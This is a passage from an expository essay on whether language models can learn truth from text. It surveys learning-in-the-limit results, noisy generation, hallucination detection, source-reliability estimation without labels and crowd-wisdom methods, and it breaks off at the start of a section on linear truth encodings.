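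## Can the boundary between true and false be learned from unlabelled statements?

Birthdays follow no rule, so a learner can't infer the ones that a corpus of true sentences leaves out. Many other truths do follow rules. A learner that has read enough correct sums might work out how addition works and state sums it has never seen. To do that, it has to find the boundary between true and false from true examples alone.

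### A truthful source and a choice of models

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, study the most favourable case, in which every sentence of the corpus is true. Let T be the set of true sentences. A source q draws sentences at random, all from T. A learning rule is given n independent sentences from q, but not q or T themselves, and returns a model p. For chosen tolerances ε and δ, the rule succeeds if the falsehood rate of p is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

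By the earlier bound, a model within total variation distance ε of a source that is never wrong has a falsehood rate of at most ε. But getting that close requires a family of models that can fit the source and enough text to find the right member. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can check either condition while q is unknown.

The impossibility results apply to learners that must choose from a fixed family of models, which learning theorists call proper learners. An improper learner may return any distribution. Suppose a proper learner must choose between a model that writes about chemistry and one that writes about medicine, but its training corpus covers only geography. In one world, everything the chemistry model writes is true and everything the medicine model writes is false. In another, the reverse is true. The corpus is the same in both worlds, so in at least one of them the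 learner has at least a 50% chance of picking the model whose statements are all false, even though the other model's statements are all true.

Wu and colleagues concede that this example is rather pathological, since the source reveals nothing about either model. Their main theorem uses a source that overlaps with both. Sentences are now points on a line from 0 to 1. One model draws evenly from the left half, and the other draws evenly from the right half. There are two kinds of world:

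- In a left world, every point in the left half is true, but in the right half only a finite scatter of isolated points is true. The source draws half of its sentences evenly from the left half and the other half from the scattered points.
- A right world is the mirror image.

In a left world, the left model is always correct and the right model is practically always wrong, because a random point has zero probability of hitting a finite scatter. The learner can tell which kind of world it is in only if a sentence repeats, since only scattered points can come up twice. If there are more than 2n² scattered points, a corpus of n sentences contains a repeat with probability at most 1/4. Without a repeat, corpora from the two kinds of world follow the same distribution. By Le Cam's bound, the learner therefore picks the wrong model at least 37.5% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of world.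 For a corpus of 1,000 sentences, just over two million scattered points are enough.

The theorem shows only that no single corpus size works in every world. The scatter has to grow with the corpus, because in any one world a long enough corpus would contain repeats and reveal the answer.

It also depends on neither model being close to the source. In a left world, the left model's distance from the source is 0.5 and the right model's is 1. Next-token training is formally proper, because it always returns a member of the family that the network's architecture defines. But a network with billions of parameters is much more likely than either of these models to come close to its source, and when it does, the result about close matching applies instead.

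### Knowing what shape the truth has

An improper learner can avoid falsehood by repeating its training sentences. Wu and colleagues therefore require the model to be at least as informative as the source as well. One of their measures of informativeness is the probability the model gives to sentences outside the corpus. They prove that a learner can meet both requirements without labels if it knows that T belongs to a class of sets with finite VC dimension.

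The VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest group of sentences for which every way of labelling them true or false matches some set in the class. Suppose 1,000 towns stand in order along a road, and each sentence says that one of them lies on a particular river. If the river must follow the road for one unbroken stretch, the VC dimension is 2. For any two towns, a stretch can include both, either one alone, or neither, but for any three, no stretch can include the outer two and skip the middle one. If any combination of towns could lie on the river, the VC dimension is 1,000.

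The learning rule keeps every set in the class that contains the whole corpus. It then returns the most informative model whose falsehood rate would be within ε under every set it has kept. If the corpus places Towns 212, 340 and 655 on the river, the model can safely mention any of the 444 towns from 212 to 655, and 441 of those statements are new. With enough text, the source itself would very probably pass the same test, so the model that the rule selects is at least as informative as the source. The number of sentences required is at most of the order of

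(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where d is the VC dimension. For the hardest classes, no rule can do with fewer than about d/ε, up to a constant factor.

So truth can be learned from unlabelled true statements, but only because the learner is given a lot of information in advance about what the truth looks like. Where facts are arbitrary, d is as large as the number of facts, and the guarantee requires a corpus that covers most of them. The class can still be very broad, and Wu and colleagues give the example of the sets that a neural network can pick out. They acknowledge that their rule is not computationally efficient.

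For a proper learner, even this knowledge may not be enough. Suppose T is one of two sets of 100 sentences that share a single sentence, and the source only repeats that sentence. Here a proper learner has to return an even distribution over one of the two sets, so it can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, 99% of what its model writes is false. An improper learner can just repeat the shared sentence. Proper learning becomes possible again if the source is informative enough, meaning that the family contains a model that is truthful under every set that nearly fits the source's text.

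### Gold's game

In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner can work out exactly which set it is seeing members of. He was interested in grammar, so the field calls the sets languages, but a set can equally well hold the statements that are true in one possible world. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the game as follows:

1. The learner has a list of candidate sets L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on.
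2. An adversary, an imagined opponent, secretly picks one of them, K.
3. The adversary reveals members of K one at a time, in any order and with repeats if it likes, but every member has to come up eventually.
4. After each one, the learner guesses which set K is. Nobody tells it whether the guess is right.

The learner identifies K in the limit if all its guesses are right from some step onwards.

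Gold showed that no learner is guaranteed to settle on the right set from true examples alone if the candidates include every finite set and one infinite set. Suppose there are infinitely many towns, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either a finite number of them or all of them lie on a river. An adversary chooses the order of the true statements, and repeats "Town 1 lies on a river" until the learner guesses that Town 1 is the only river town. A successful learner must eventually guess this, because the guess would be correct if the adversary repeated the sentence for ever. The adversary then adds Town 2 and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses exactly those two towns, then adds Town 3, and so on. Every town eventually comes up, so the right set is all the towns, but the learner guesses a finite set infinitely many times. A learner that guesses "all towns" from the start fails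 if only seven towns lie on a river, because no true statement will ever contradict its guess.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly when identification is possible. Each candidate set L needs a telltale, which is a finite group of L's members that is not wholly contained in any smaller candidate within L. If the learner is a computer program, it must also be able to list the telltales. In Gold's example, the set of all towns has no telltale, because any finite group of towns is itself a candidate. If the candidates are instead the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, then the number i is a telltale for the multiples of i, and the learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. Most infinite collections of candidate sets that interest researchers fail Angluin's condition.

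Identification can be impossible even where Wu and colleagues' result applies. Suppose the road runs endlessly in both directions, and a river passes either every town or only those east of some point. The VC dimension is only 1, so a learner can make its falsehood rate arbitrarily low. But it can never determine whether the river has a starting point, because any finite set of towns on the river also fits a river that starts at the westernmost of them.

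### Stating new truths without knowing the boundary

That example also shows that a learner may not need to identify K. After seeing one river town, it can safely name any town further east. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that something similar works for every countable list of infinite sets (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). In their version of the game, the learner outputs a string at each step and succeeds if, from some step onwards, every output is a member of K that the adversary has not yet revealed.

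The obvious method is to trust the first set on the list until the text contradicts it, then move to the next. This fails if a set that contains all of K and more comes earlier in the list, since true text never contradicts it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method avoids the trap by preferring smaller sets. They call a set critical if it contains everything revealed so far and is a subset of every earlier set on the list that also does. At step t, the learner finds the critical sets among the first t on the list, takes the last of them and outputs a new member of it. The proof has three steps:

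1. Only finitely many sets come before K on the list. Each one that doesn't contain all of K lacks some member of K, and drops out once the adversary reveals that member.
2. From then on, every earlier set still in play contains K, so K is critical.
3. Each critical set is a subset of the critical sets before it. The last one is therefore K or a subset of K, and every member of it is true.

For example, suppose the list is all positive whole numbers, then the even numbers, then the multiples of 4, and K is the even numbers. At the first step, the learner considers only the first set and may output 1, which is false. If the adversary starts with 4, 8 and 12, the learner settles on the multiples of 4 and outputs 16, which is still even although the learner has the wrong set. When 6 appears, the learner rules out the multiples of 4 and moves to the even numbers.

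This result is surprisingly strong, but it is consistent with the argument from identical text. In that argument, the first world and the reversed world could share a corpus because the source was wrong about some towns. Here everything in the text is true, so two worlds that fit it agree on every statement it contains, and the learner can look for further statements on which they also agree.

The theorem sets no limit on how many falsehoods the learner states before it states only truths. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) prove a limit for finite lists of candidate sets. With N sets, their learner makes at most log₂ N false statements, so a list of a million sets allows at most 19. Every set starts with a weight of 1, and the learner outputs the unseen string for which the sets containing it have the greatest total weight. The adversary then reveals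 a true string. Sets that lack the revealed string have their weight cut to zero, and sets that contain it but lack the learner's output have their weight doubled. The total weight starts at N and never grows, because the sets containing the learner's string weighed at least as much as those containing the revealed one. Each false output doubles the weight of K, which can't exceed N.

For an infinite list, the number of false statements the learner makes grows only with the logarithm of K's position in the list. But Kleinberg and colleagues show that a learner with so few mistakes may make its last one later than other methods do.

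### Breadth without falsehood

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner stays truthful by limiting its output to ever smaller parts of K. They asked whether a learner could instead cover everything true and nothing false. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered no for a large class of generators. Their learner receives independent random samples from a distribution that gives every member of K some probability. It is consistent if the probability that it can output anything outside K goes to zero as the sample grows, and it has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen member of K goes to one. If Angluin's condition fails, no next-token generator can achieve both consistency and breadth, regardless of training.

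This is because such a generator could output all of K and nothing else, so anyone able to check whether a given string is among its possible outputs could tell which statements are false. That would be enough to identify K, which is impossible for these collections. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this check is always possible for a generator that produces one token at a time. They also report that later work extended the impossibility to other generators, under a variant of Angluin's condition.

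Consistency is easy to achieve if breadth is not required, and for every countable collection the probability of failure falls exponentially with the size of the sample. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kleinberg and Wei also found a learner that eventually states only truths while covering at least an eighth of K, counted along a fixed ordering of the strings.

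The impossibility result concerns which strings a model can output, however rarely, so it implies little about falsehood rates. For example, a learner could repeat a random training sentence n − 1 times out of n and otherwise output a random string of characters. It could output every truth, and its falsehood rate would be at most 1/n. Kalavasis and colleagues note that allowing repeats does not change their results. Ordinary language models automatically fail the consistency requirement because they give every string a nonzero probability.

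### Adding false statements to the text

So far the text has contained no falsehoods, but the web contains many. Three papers examine what happens when the adversary also inserts unmarked false strings: *Generation from Noisy Examples* (Raman and Raman, 2025), *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026), and the paper by Mehrotra and colleagues.

| False strings in the text | Can a learner end up stating only new truths? | What is lost |
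|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, for every countable collection | Full breadth, unless the collection is identifiable |
| A finite number | Yes, for every countable collection | For some collections, a sample size that works for every candidate set |
| Infinitely many, but a share that shrinks to zero | Yes, for every countable collection | For some collections, coverage of any fixed share of the truths |
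| A constant share c | Only for some collections, including all those with fewer than 1/c sets | The general guarantee |

A finite number of false strings does little harm in the long run, because a learner that always ignores the first half of what it has read will eventually have only true strings left. But the learner doesn't know when this has happened. Raman and Raman constructed a countable collection of sets for which one sample size is enough for every set when the text is clean, but none is once the adversary may change a single example.

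Li and Zhang found that if a collection still has a sufficient sample size with one false string, it also has one with any larger finite number of false strings, though the size may grow. The same holds if the sample size may differ from one candidate set to another. They report a contrasting result by Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang for learners that only have to succeed eventually. In that setting, for every number i, some collection can tolerate i false strings but not i + 1. Such collections must be uncountable, since Raman and Raman's result covers all the countable ones.

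When the text contains infinitely many false strings, ignoring its first half no longer works. Mehrotra and colleagues' learner instead ranks the candidate sets and moves a set down whenever too much of the text so far lies outside it. If the share of false strings shrinks to zero, the true set K moves down only finitely often, while sets that fit badly keep moving down. This works even if the text leaves out any number of true strings.

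When a constant share of the text is false, a learner may be unable to stop stating falsehoods, as an example with six possible worlds shows. Suppose an endless supply of statements is divided into six groups, with the statements in group 1 false only in world 1, those in group 2 false only in world 2, and so on. A text that takes one new statement from each group in turn is about 83% true in every world. But every statement is false in one of the worlds, so in at least one world the learner will go on stating falsehoods forever. Knowing that most of the text is true doesn't help, because each statement appears only once and the learner can't follow the majority, as it could if many people had written about the same town. Still, a learner that drew equally on all six groups would be right five times out of six, so its falsehood rate need be no worse than the text's.

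Coverage falls sooner as false strings become more common. If the text contains only finitely many false strings, a learner can still cover an eighth of the truths. If it contains infinitely many but their share shrinks to zero, then for some collections a learner can't guarantee covering any positive share. Mehrotra and colleagues show that the order of the text can restore some coverage. They suppose that the nth string, if true, comes from the first Mn truths in a fixed order, which one can think of as running from easy to hard. With M = 10, the set of strings that the learner can produce then covers nearly a tenth of the truths, as long as the false share still shrinks to zero. They suggest that this may help explain why training models on easier examples first is useful.

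### Detecting falsehoods

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program that learns from true statements could detect when a model hallucinates. Let K be the set of true statements and G the set of strings that the model can output. The detector sees the members of K one by one, and can check whether any given string belongs to G. At each step it decides whether G lies entirely inside K, and its answers must be correct from some step onwards.

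They prove that this is possible exactly when K is identifiable. If K is identifiable, a detector can identify it and then check the model's outputs against it one by one. Conversely, if a detector exists, a learner can use it to identify K. The learner runs the detector on each candidate set in place of G, and guesses the first candidate that contains all the text so far and that the detector places inside K. In the limit, a set that passes both tests contains K and lies inside K, so it is K. Detection is therefore harder than generation, where a learner can keep to statements that are safely true instead of having to judge whatever the model outputs.

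Karbasi and colleagues give the sets of multiples of each whole number as an example of a collection for which detection is impossible. This is a mistake, because a learner can identify those sets by taking greatest common divisors, and by their own theorem detection is then possible. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector eventually sees every string, labelled as true or false, because each wrong candidate disagrees with some label. Kalavasis and colleagues find that negative examples also make breadth without falsehood possible. Both papers present these results as support for training on human feedback. They seem right that such feedback helps, but the theorems assume that the labels are always correct and eventually cover every string, while human raters make mistakes and see only a tiny part of what a model might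 say.

Ordinary writing also supplies some negative examples, because it includes denials. "Town 12 does not lie on a river" implies that "Town 12 lies on a river" is false. Suppose each candidate set is a complete world, meaning that for every statement, it contains either that statement or its denial, but not both. No such set can be part of a larger one, because the larger set would have to contain some statement and its denial. A learner can then guess the first set on the list that contains every statement seen so far. Every wrong set listed before the true set K lacks some true statement, and is ruled out when that statement appears. The learner can therefore identify the boundary without labels for any countable list of complete worlds, provided that the text is true and eventually includes every true denial. Real writing falls well short of the second condition, because people seldom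 deny things that nobody has claimed.

### From the game to next-token training

The negative results depend little on the worst-case order of the text, which may look like their least realistic assumption. Kalavasis and colleagues prove theirs for random samples, and Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also hold for random data.

Requiring the collection to be countable also excludes little. The sets of strings that a computer program can list form a countable collection, and it is hard to think of a realistic candidate outside it. The more demanding assumption is that the learner has a list of the candidate worlds and can check whether a given statement is true in each one, and nobody has such a list for the statements on the web.

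The game also lets the learner choose its topics. Mehrotra and colleagues remark that a program printing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts, but any valid continuation counts, so a model could meet the requirement without giving the fact the user wanted.

The largest gap is the training objective. The learners that succeed in these games rule out candidate sets and choose smaller ones when uncertain, whereas next-token training favours covering too much over covering too little. A model's loss is infinite if it gives zero probability to a true string that appears in the text, but rises by only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats per string, if it moves 5% of its probability to false strings and is otherwise perfect. The positive results therefore show that true text can contain enough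 information for some learner to become truthful, but not that distribution matching would produce that learner. The negative result about breadth applies to next-token generators however they are trained, although it rules out only generating no falsehoods at all.

There is also no reason to expect the share of false statements on the web to shrink to zero as the corpus grows, so a constant share is the realistic case. The general guarantee fails in that case, and the six worlds show that more text of the same kind would not restore it. But every statement in the game comes without an author, whereas many real documents name their source, and several sources often write about the same fact.

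## When does disagreement between sources reveal which of them is right?

Suppose that five sources write about each of the 1,000 towns. Each source reports correctly on 80% of the towns, and their mistakes are independent, so an error by one doesn't make an error by another more likely. A reader who goes with the majority is right whenever at least three of the five sources are. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. For four it is 41.0%, and for five 32.8%. The reader is therefore right about 94% of the time, more often than any single source, without checking any of the towns.

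The mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If voters are right or wrong independently, and all have the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). With eleven sources that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and five sources that are each right 20% of the time give a correct majority only 6% of the time.

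### Models that outperform their sources

A base model that matches the five-source corpus perfectly gives each verdict a probability equal to the share of sources that state it. If it draws its answers from those probabilities, it is right 80% of the time, like its sources. If it always gives the most probable verdict, it reports the majority view and is right 94% of the time.

Most software for generating text has a setting, the temperature τ, that moves a model between these two behaviours. The software raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.1 a verdict's probability rises from 60% to 98%, and near zero the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

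In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model can outperform every source it imitates. They proved that a perfect imitator can't outperform its best source at temperature τ = 1 if every source is equally likely to answer every question. Its output is an average of the sources, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best one. At low temperatures, the model can outperform them all if the most probable answers score better than the best source. Even one source is enough if it makes fresh random errors each time it answers. The single source in the original toy corpus repeats its mistakes, so a lower temperature would not help there.

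Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, with players as the sources. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on lichess.org games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or the position on the board. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels.

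At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not beat its limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players vary less in the moves they choose, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. Moves did vary less in the datasets with higher limits. But the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and their explanation rests on only three models.

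For the model limited to 1000, sampling at a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the hidden vote removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the exercise with facts. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that GPT-2 could not have learned them already. Each simulated source was right about a set share of the facts and had a false belief in place of each of the others. With 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts, the trained model completed over 80% of them correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it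 sampled its answers at temperature τ = 1, its accuracy was close to that of the sources.

Condorcet's requirement that each source be right more than half the time applies to yes-or-no questions, while these questions had many possible wrong answers. If 20 of 100 sources name the right person and the other 80 scatter their answers over dozens of wrong names, the right name is still the most common.

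### Recovering accuracy without an answer key

A majority vote gives every source the same weight, even if some are much more reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate reliability when nobody knows the right answers, as when several clinicians assess the same patients. Their method starts with a guess at the truth, usually the majority view, and scores each source against it. It then weights the sources by those scores to revise the guess, and repeats until the results settle. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, warn that the method can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the exponent in the method's convergence rate is optimal.

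Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, give a more direct calculation. Let G be +1 if a town lies on a river and −1 if it doesn't, and let Xᵢ be source i's report in the same code. The product GXᵢ is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. For a source with accuracy aᵢ, its average is

θᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1,

which is also the tracking score T of a model that copies that source perfectly. Now multiply the reports of two sources. Since G² = 1, XᵢXⱼ equals (GXᵢ)(GXⱼ), and if the errors are independent, the average of this product is

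Cᵢⱼ = θᵢθⱼ.

A reader can calculate Cᵢⱼ without knowing any of the facts, because XᵢXⱼ is +1 when the two sources agree and −1 when they disagree. Take three sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so that θ is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2:

| Pair of sources | How often they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 74% | 0.48 |
| First and third | 58% | 0.16 |
| Second and third | 56% | 0.12 |

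Multiplying the two averages that involve the first source and dividing by the third average cancels everything except θ₁:

θ₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64.

So θ₁ is 0.8, up to its sign, and the first source's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives θ₂² = 0.36 and θ₃² = 0.04, which correspond to accuracies of 80% and 60%. The share of towns on a river doesn't matter, as long as each source is as accurate about dry towns as about river towns. When this isn't true, Parisi and colleagues show that a similar calculation still ranks the sources by balanced accuracy, the average of a source's accuracy on true "yes" cases and its accuracy on true "no" cases.

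Disagreement between two sources is not enough to reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose they answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors, and each question scores +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. An average score of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%. Bonald and Combes prove that recovering the accuracies requires at least three sources that do better or worse than chance.

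The method also needs a lot of text when some sources are weak. With 1,000 towns, the average of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the result is very rough. With 100,000 towns, the standard error falls to 0.003, and that error alone shifts the first source's estimated accuracy only between about 89% and 91%. According to Bonald and Combes, the number of questions needed for a given precision grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of the sources' reliability, so halving that measure requires about 16 times as many questions.

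Once a reader knows the accuracies, the best yes-or-no verdict comes from a weighted vote in which a source with accuracy a has weight ln(a/(1 − a)). Here the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. The first source outweighs the other two combined, so the best rule is to follow it, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. A majority vote would be right only 87.6% of the time.

The reader can also use the accuracies to work out how confident to be. Suppose true and false are equally likely at the outset. If all three sources agree, their verdict is 98% likely to be correct. If the first source disagrees with both of the others, its verdict is only 60% likely to be correct. Unlabelled text can therefore contain enough information for calibrated answers about the world, but this does not show whether a network trained to match the text performs any such calculation.

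### Which way round?

The calculation gives θ² but not the sign of θ. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement as 90%, 80% and 60%, because reversing the sign of every θ leaves all the products unchanged. The reversed world is therefore still possible with three sources. Their agreement determines everything about their accuracies except whether to believe the reports or their opposites.

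An assumption about the sources' overall reliability can settle which of them are right. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most sources beat chance, and Bonald and Combes assume that the sources' reliability, θ, is positive on average. Neither assumption helps much when reliable and misleading sources nearly balance out. Bonald and Combes consider a case in which two sources contradict two others equally strongly and the rest are barely better than chance. Swapping which pair is right changes the pattern of agreement only slightly, so it takes a great many questions to tell which pair is right.

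A few verified facts can replace the assumption. Suppose a reader starts from even odds, visits two towns, and finds that the first source was right about both. The probability of this is 0.9² = 0.81 if the source's accuracy is 90%, and 0.1² = 0.01 if it is 10%. The odds are now 81 to 1 that the reports are the right way round. If the reader instead verified a single town and all three sources were right about it, the odds would be 54 to 1.

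### Copying between sources

All of this depends on independent errors. Now replace the second source with a website that reprints everything the third one says. The accuracies are then 90%, 60% and 60%. The first source's average product with each of the others is 0.16, and the other two always agree, so theirs is 1. The formula gives

θ₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256,

and therefore an accuracy of 58% for the best source. For each of the other two it gives θ² = 0.16 × 1 / 0.16 = 1, a perfect record. A weighted vote would follow the two copies every time and be right about 60% of the towns. A simple majority would do no better.

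With three sources there are three averages and three unknown accuracies, so the averages can't reveal the mistake. A fourth source allows a check, because independent errors require C₁₂C₃₄, C₁₃C₂₄ and C₁₄C₂₃ to be equal. If we add a copy of the third source to the original three, the first product is 0.48 and the other two are 0.019, so some of the sources must share errors.

But the check doesn't show which ones. The third and fourth sources may be copies of each other, or they may both always be right while the first and second share errors. Both explanations fit the reports equally well, and every source beats chance in both, so the usual assumption about signs doesn't help. More independent sources would make the first explanation simpler, since the second would require all of them to share errors. Finding copied wording, or visiting a town where the first and third sources disagree,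 could also settle it.

Partial copying can be harmless in a large enough crowd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each person copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 80% of the time when judging alone. If people copy the leader half the time, only 40% of them are right when the leader is wrong, so even a huge crowd is no more reliable than the leader. If they copy less than 37.5% of the time, more than half are expected to be right even when the leader is wrong, so the majority view in a large enough crowd is almost certainly correct.

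### Errors with a common cause

Sources can share errors without reading one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the causes. It also notes that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but doesn't make their errors independent.

Suppose every source relies on the same old map, which is correct for 90% of the towns. Each source reads the map correctly 80% of the time, and the sources make errors independently. A single source is then correct for 74% of the towns, including those where a misreading happens to correct the map. A majority of five sources is correct for about 85%. As more sources join, the majority matches the map more often, so its accuracy approaches but never exceeds 90%.

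The calculation without labels does worse here than the vote. Each pair of sources has an average product of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the formula gives every source an accuracy of 80%. The method finds whatever the sources have in common, whether or not it is true, so this figure is how accurately they report the map, not the towns. Adding sources would not expose the problem, because all the products match perfectly.

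The jury theorems face a version of the same difficulty. The sources are independent again if we consider the cases where the map is right separately from those where it is wrong. But when the map is wrong, each source is right only 20% of the time, which violates Condorcet's other condition. The version of the theorem that the Encyclopedia favours allows for such cases. It requires only that helpful circumstances be at least as likely as equally misleading ones, and under it larger groups do better but don't become infallible.

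In practice, programs that learn from similar data also share errors. Parisi and colleagues tested their method on 33 machine-learning programs and 17 datasets. Errors were roughly independent on some datasets, but on others many programs made identical mistakes. *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (Afshar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes the dependence between predictors in its statistical model. This can correct for overlap among some predictors, but it can't reveal an error that all of them share.

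### Coordinated falsehood

Parisi and colleagues also considered a cartel, a group of sources that promotes its own list of answers. Their method finds the strongest common pattern in the reports and weights each source by how closely it follows that pattern. Honest sources share one pattern, and the cartel adds a second. Given enough questions, the method ignores the cartel if the cartel's answers are unrelated to the truth and the honest pattern is stronger. In simulations with 100 sources, the method was still almost perfect when a fifth of them belonged to a cartel, while the majority vote did much worse. All the methods failed once the cartel was large enough.

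Whether a cartel counts as large depends on how closely its members follow their shared list, as well as on how many members it has. The strength of the honest pattern is proportional to the sum of θ² over the honest sources, and the cartel's strength is the same sum over its members, with θ measured against their list. A hundred independent sources that are each 60% accurate contribute 100 × 0.2² = 4. Five cartel members who always follow their list contribute 5 × 1² = 5, so the method follows the cartel and is right half the time. A simple majority of all 105 sources would still be right about 97% of the time. Weighting by agreement therefore protects against a cartel only when the honest sources are reliable enough to agree with one another.

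### Accuracy that varies with the topic

The calculation also assumes that each source has one accuracy. Suppose that half of the questions are about rivers and half are about history. Two sources are 90% accurate on rivers and 60% on history, and a third is 60% accurate on rivers and 90% on history. All three are right 75% of the time overall. But if a reader mixes the topics, the average product is 0.34 for the two river specialists and 0.16 for each of the other pairs. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 79% for each river specialist and 64% for the history specialist, because two of the three share a speciality. Separating the topics fixes this, but leaves less text for each estimate. Some questions are also harder than others for every source. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, estimate the difficulty of each question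 along with the ability of each source.

Specialisation can also help, if people write mostly about what they know. Take two sources that write equal amounts, each 95% accurate in its own field and 55% in the other's. Each would score 75% on questions drawn equally from both fields. If each devotes 90% of its writing to its own field, a model that matches the text at temperature τ = 1 is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91% of the time. The model beats both sources without lowering the temperature, because 90% of the text on each field comes from the source that specialises in it.

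Abreu and colleagues found this effect in their fictional world, where they divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. With enough sources, models approached perfect accuracy even when each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the sources kept more closely to their own areas.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

When most people share a misconception, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to overrule the majority by also asking people to predict how others will answer. Most of the people they surveyed wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and expected almost everyone else to agree. Those who disagreed, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. Prelec and colleagues choose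 the answer that gets more votes than people predict on average, which they call the surprisingly popular answer. In this example, that answer is "no", which is correct.

To see why this can work, suppose that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not. Suppose also that everyone knows these two figures but not which case is true, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say "yes". Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60% say "yes", and "no" gets a larger share than people predicted.

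Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues show this with two invented populations whose members reason perfectly by Bayes' rule. One considers Philadelphia, and the other considers whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Prior probability of "yes" | 58% | 33% |
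| "Yes" votes if "yes" is correct | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if "no" is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidences are identical for both questions, so any rule that uses only those must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The predictions differ, so a rule can use them to distinguish the two questions.

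The proof for yes-or-no questions starts from the fact that the correct answer gets more votes than it would if the other answer were correct. Each person predicts a weighted average of those two vote shares, so the average prediction is lower than the actual share. This requires people to share a prior, to know how opinion would divide in each case, and to receive independent evidence. There must also be many people, and some must vote incorrectly. Even then, the method finds only the answer that the available evidence best supports, so it would not correct the old map.

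Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The advantage might be smaller on ordinary questions, because the majority was often wrong on the questions in this set. The questions on capitals all named a state's largest city, and the researchers chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority had got about half of them wrong in earlier trials.

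A corpus contains no survey of predictions, but some sentences do report what the writer thinks other people believe, such as "most people think the capital is Sydney, but it is Canberra". In principle, these sentences can help expose a mistaken majority. They can also mislead, because conspiracy theorists also say that most people disagree with them. Suppose that 10% of people believe the earth is flat and correctly predict that figure, while everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, below the actual 10%, so the flat earth becomes the surprisingly popular answer. The method fails here because most people underestimate how common the false belief is, which violates one of the method's conditions.

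## Do models trained on mixed text come to separate true from false?

Agreement between sources can show which statements are probably true, but a network trained to predict text will use this only if doing so lowers its loss. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could, assuming that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to add that the earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

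### What a hidden truth bit is worth

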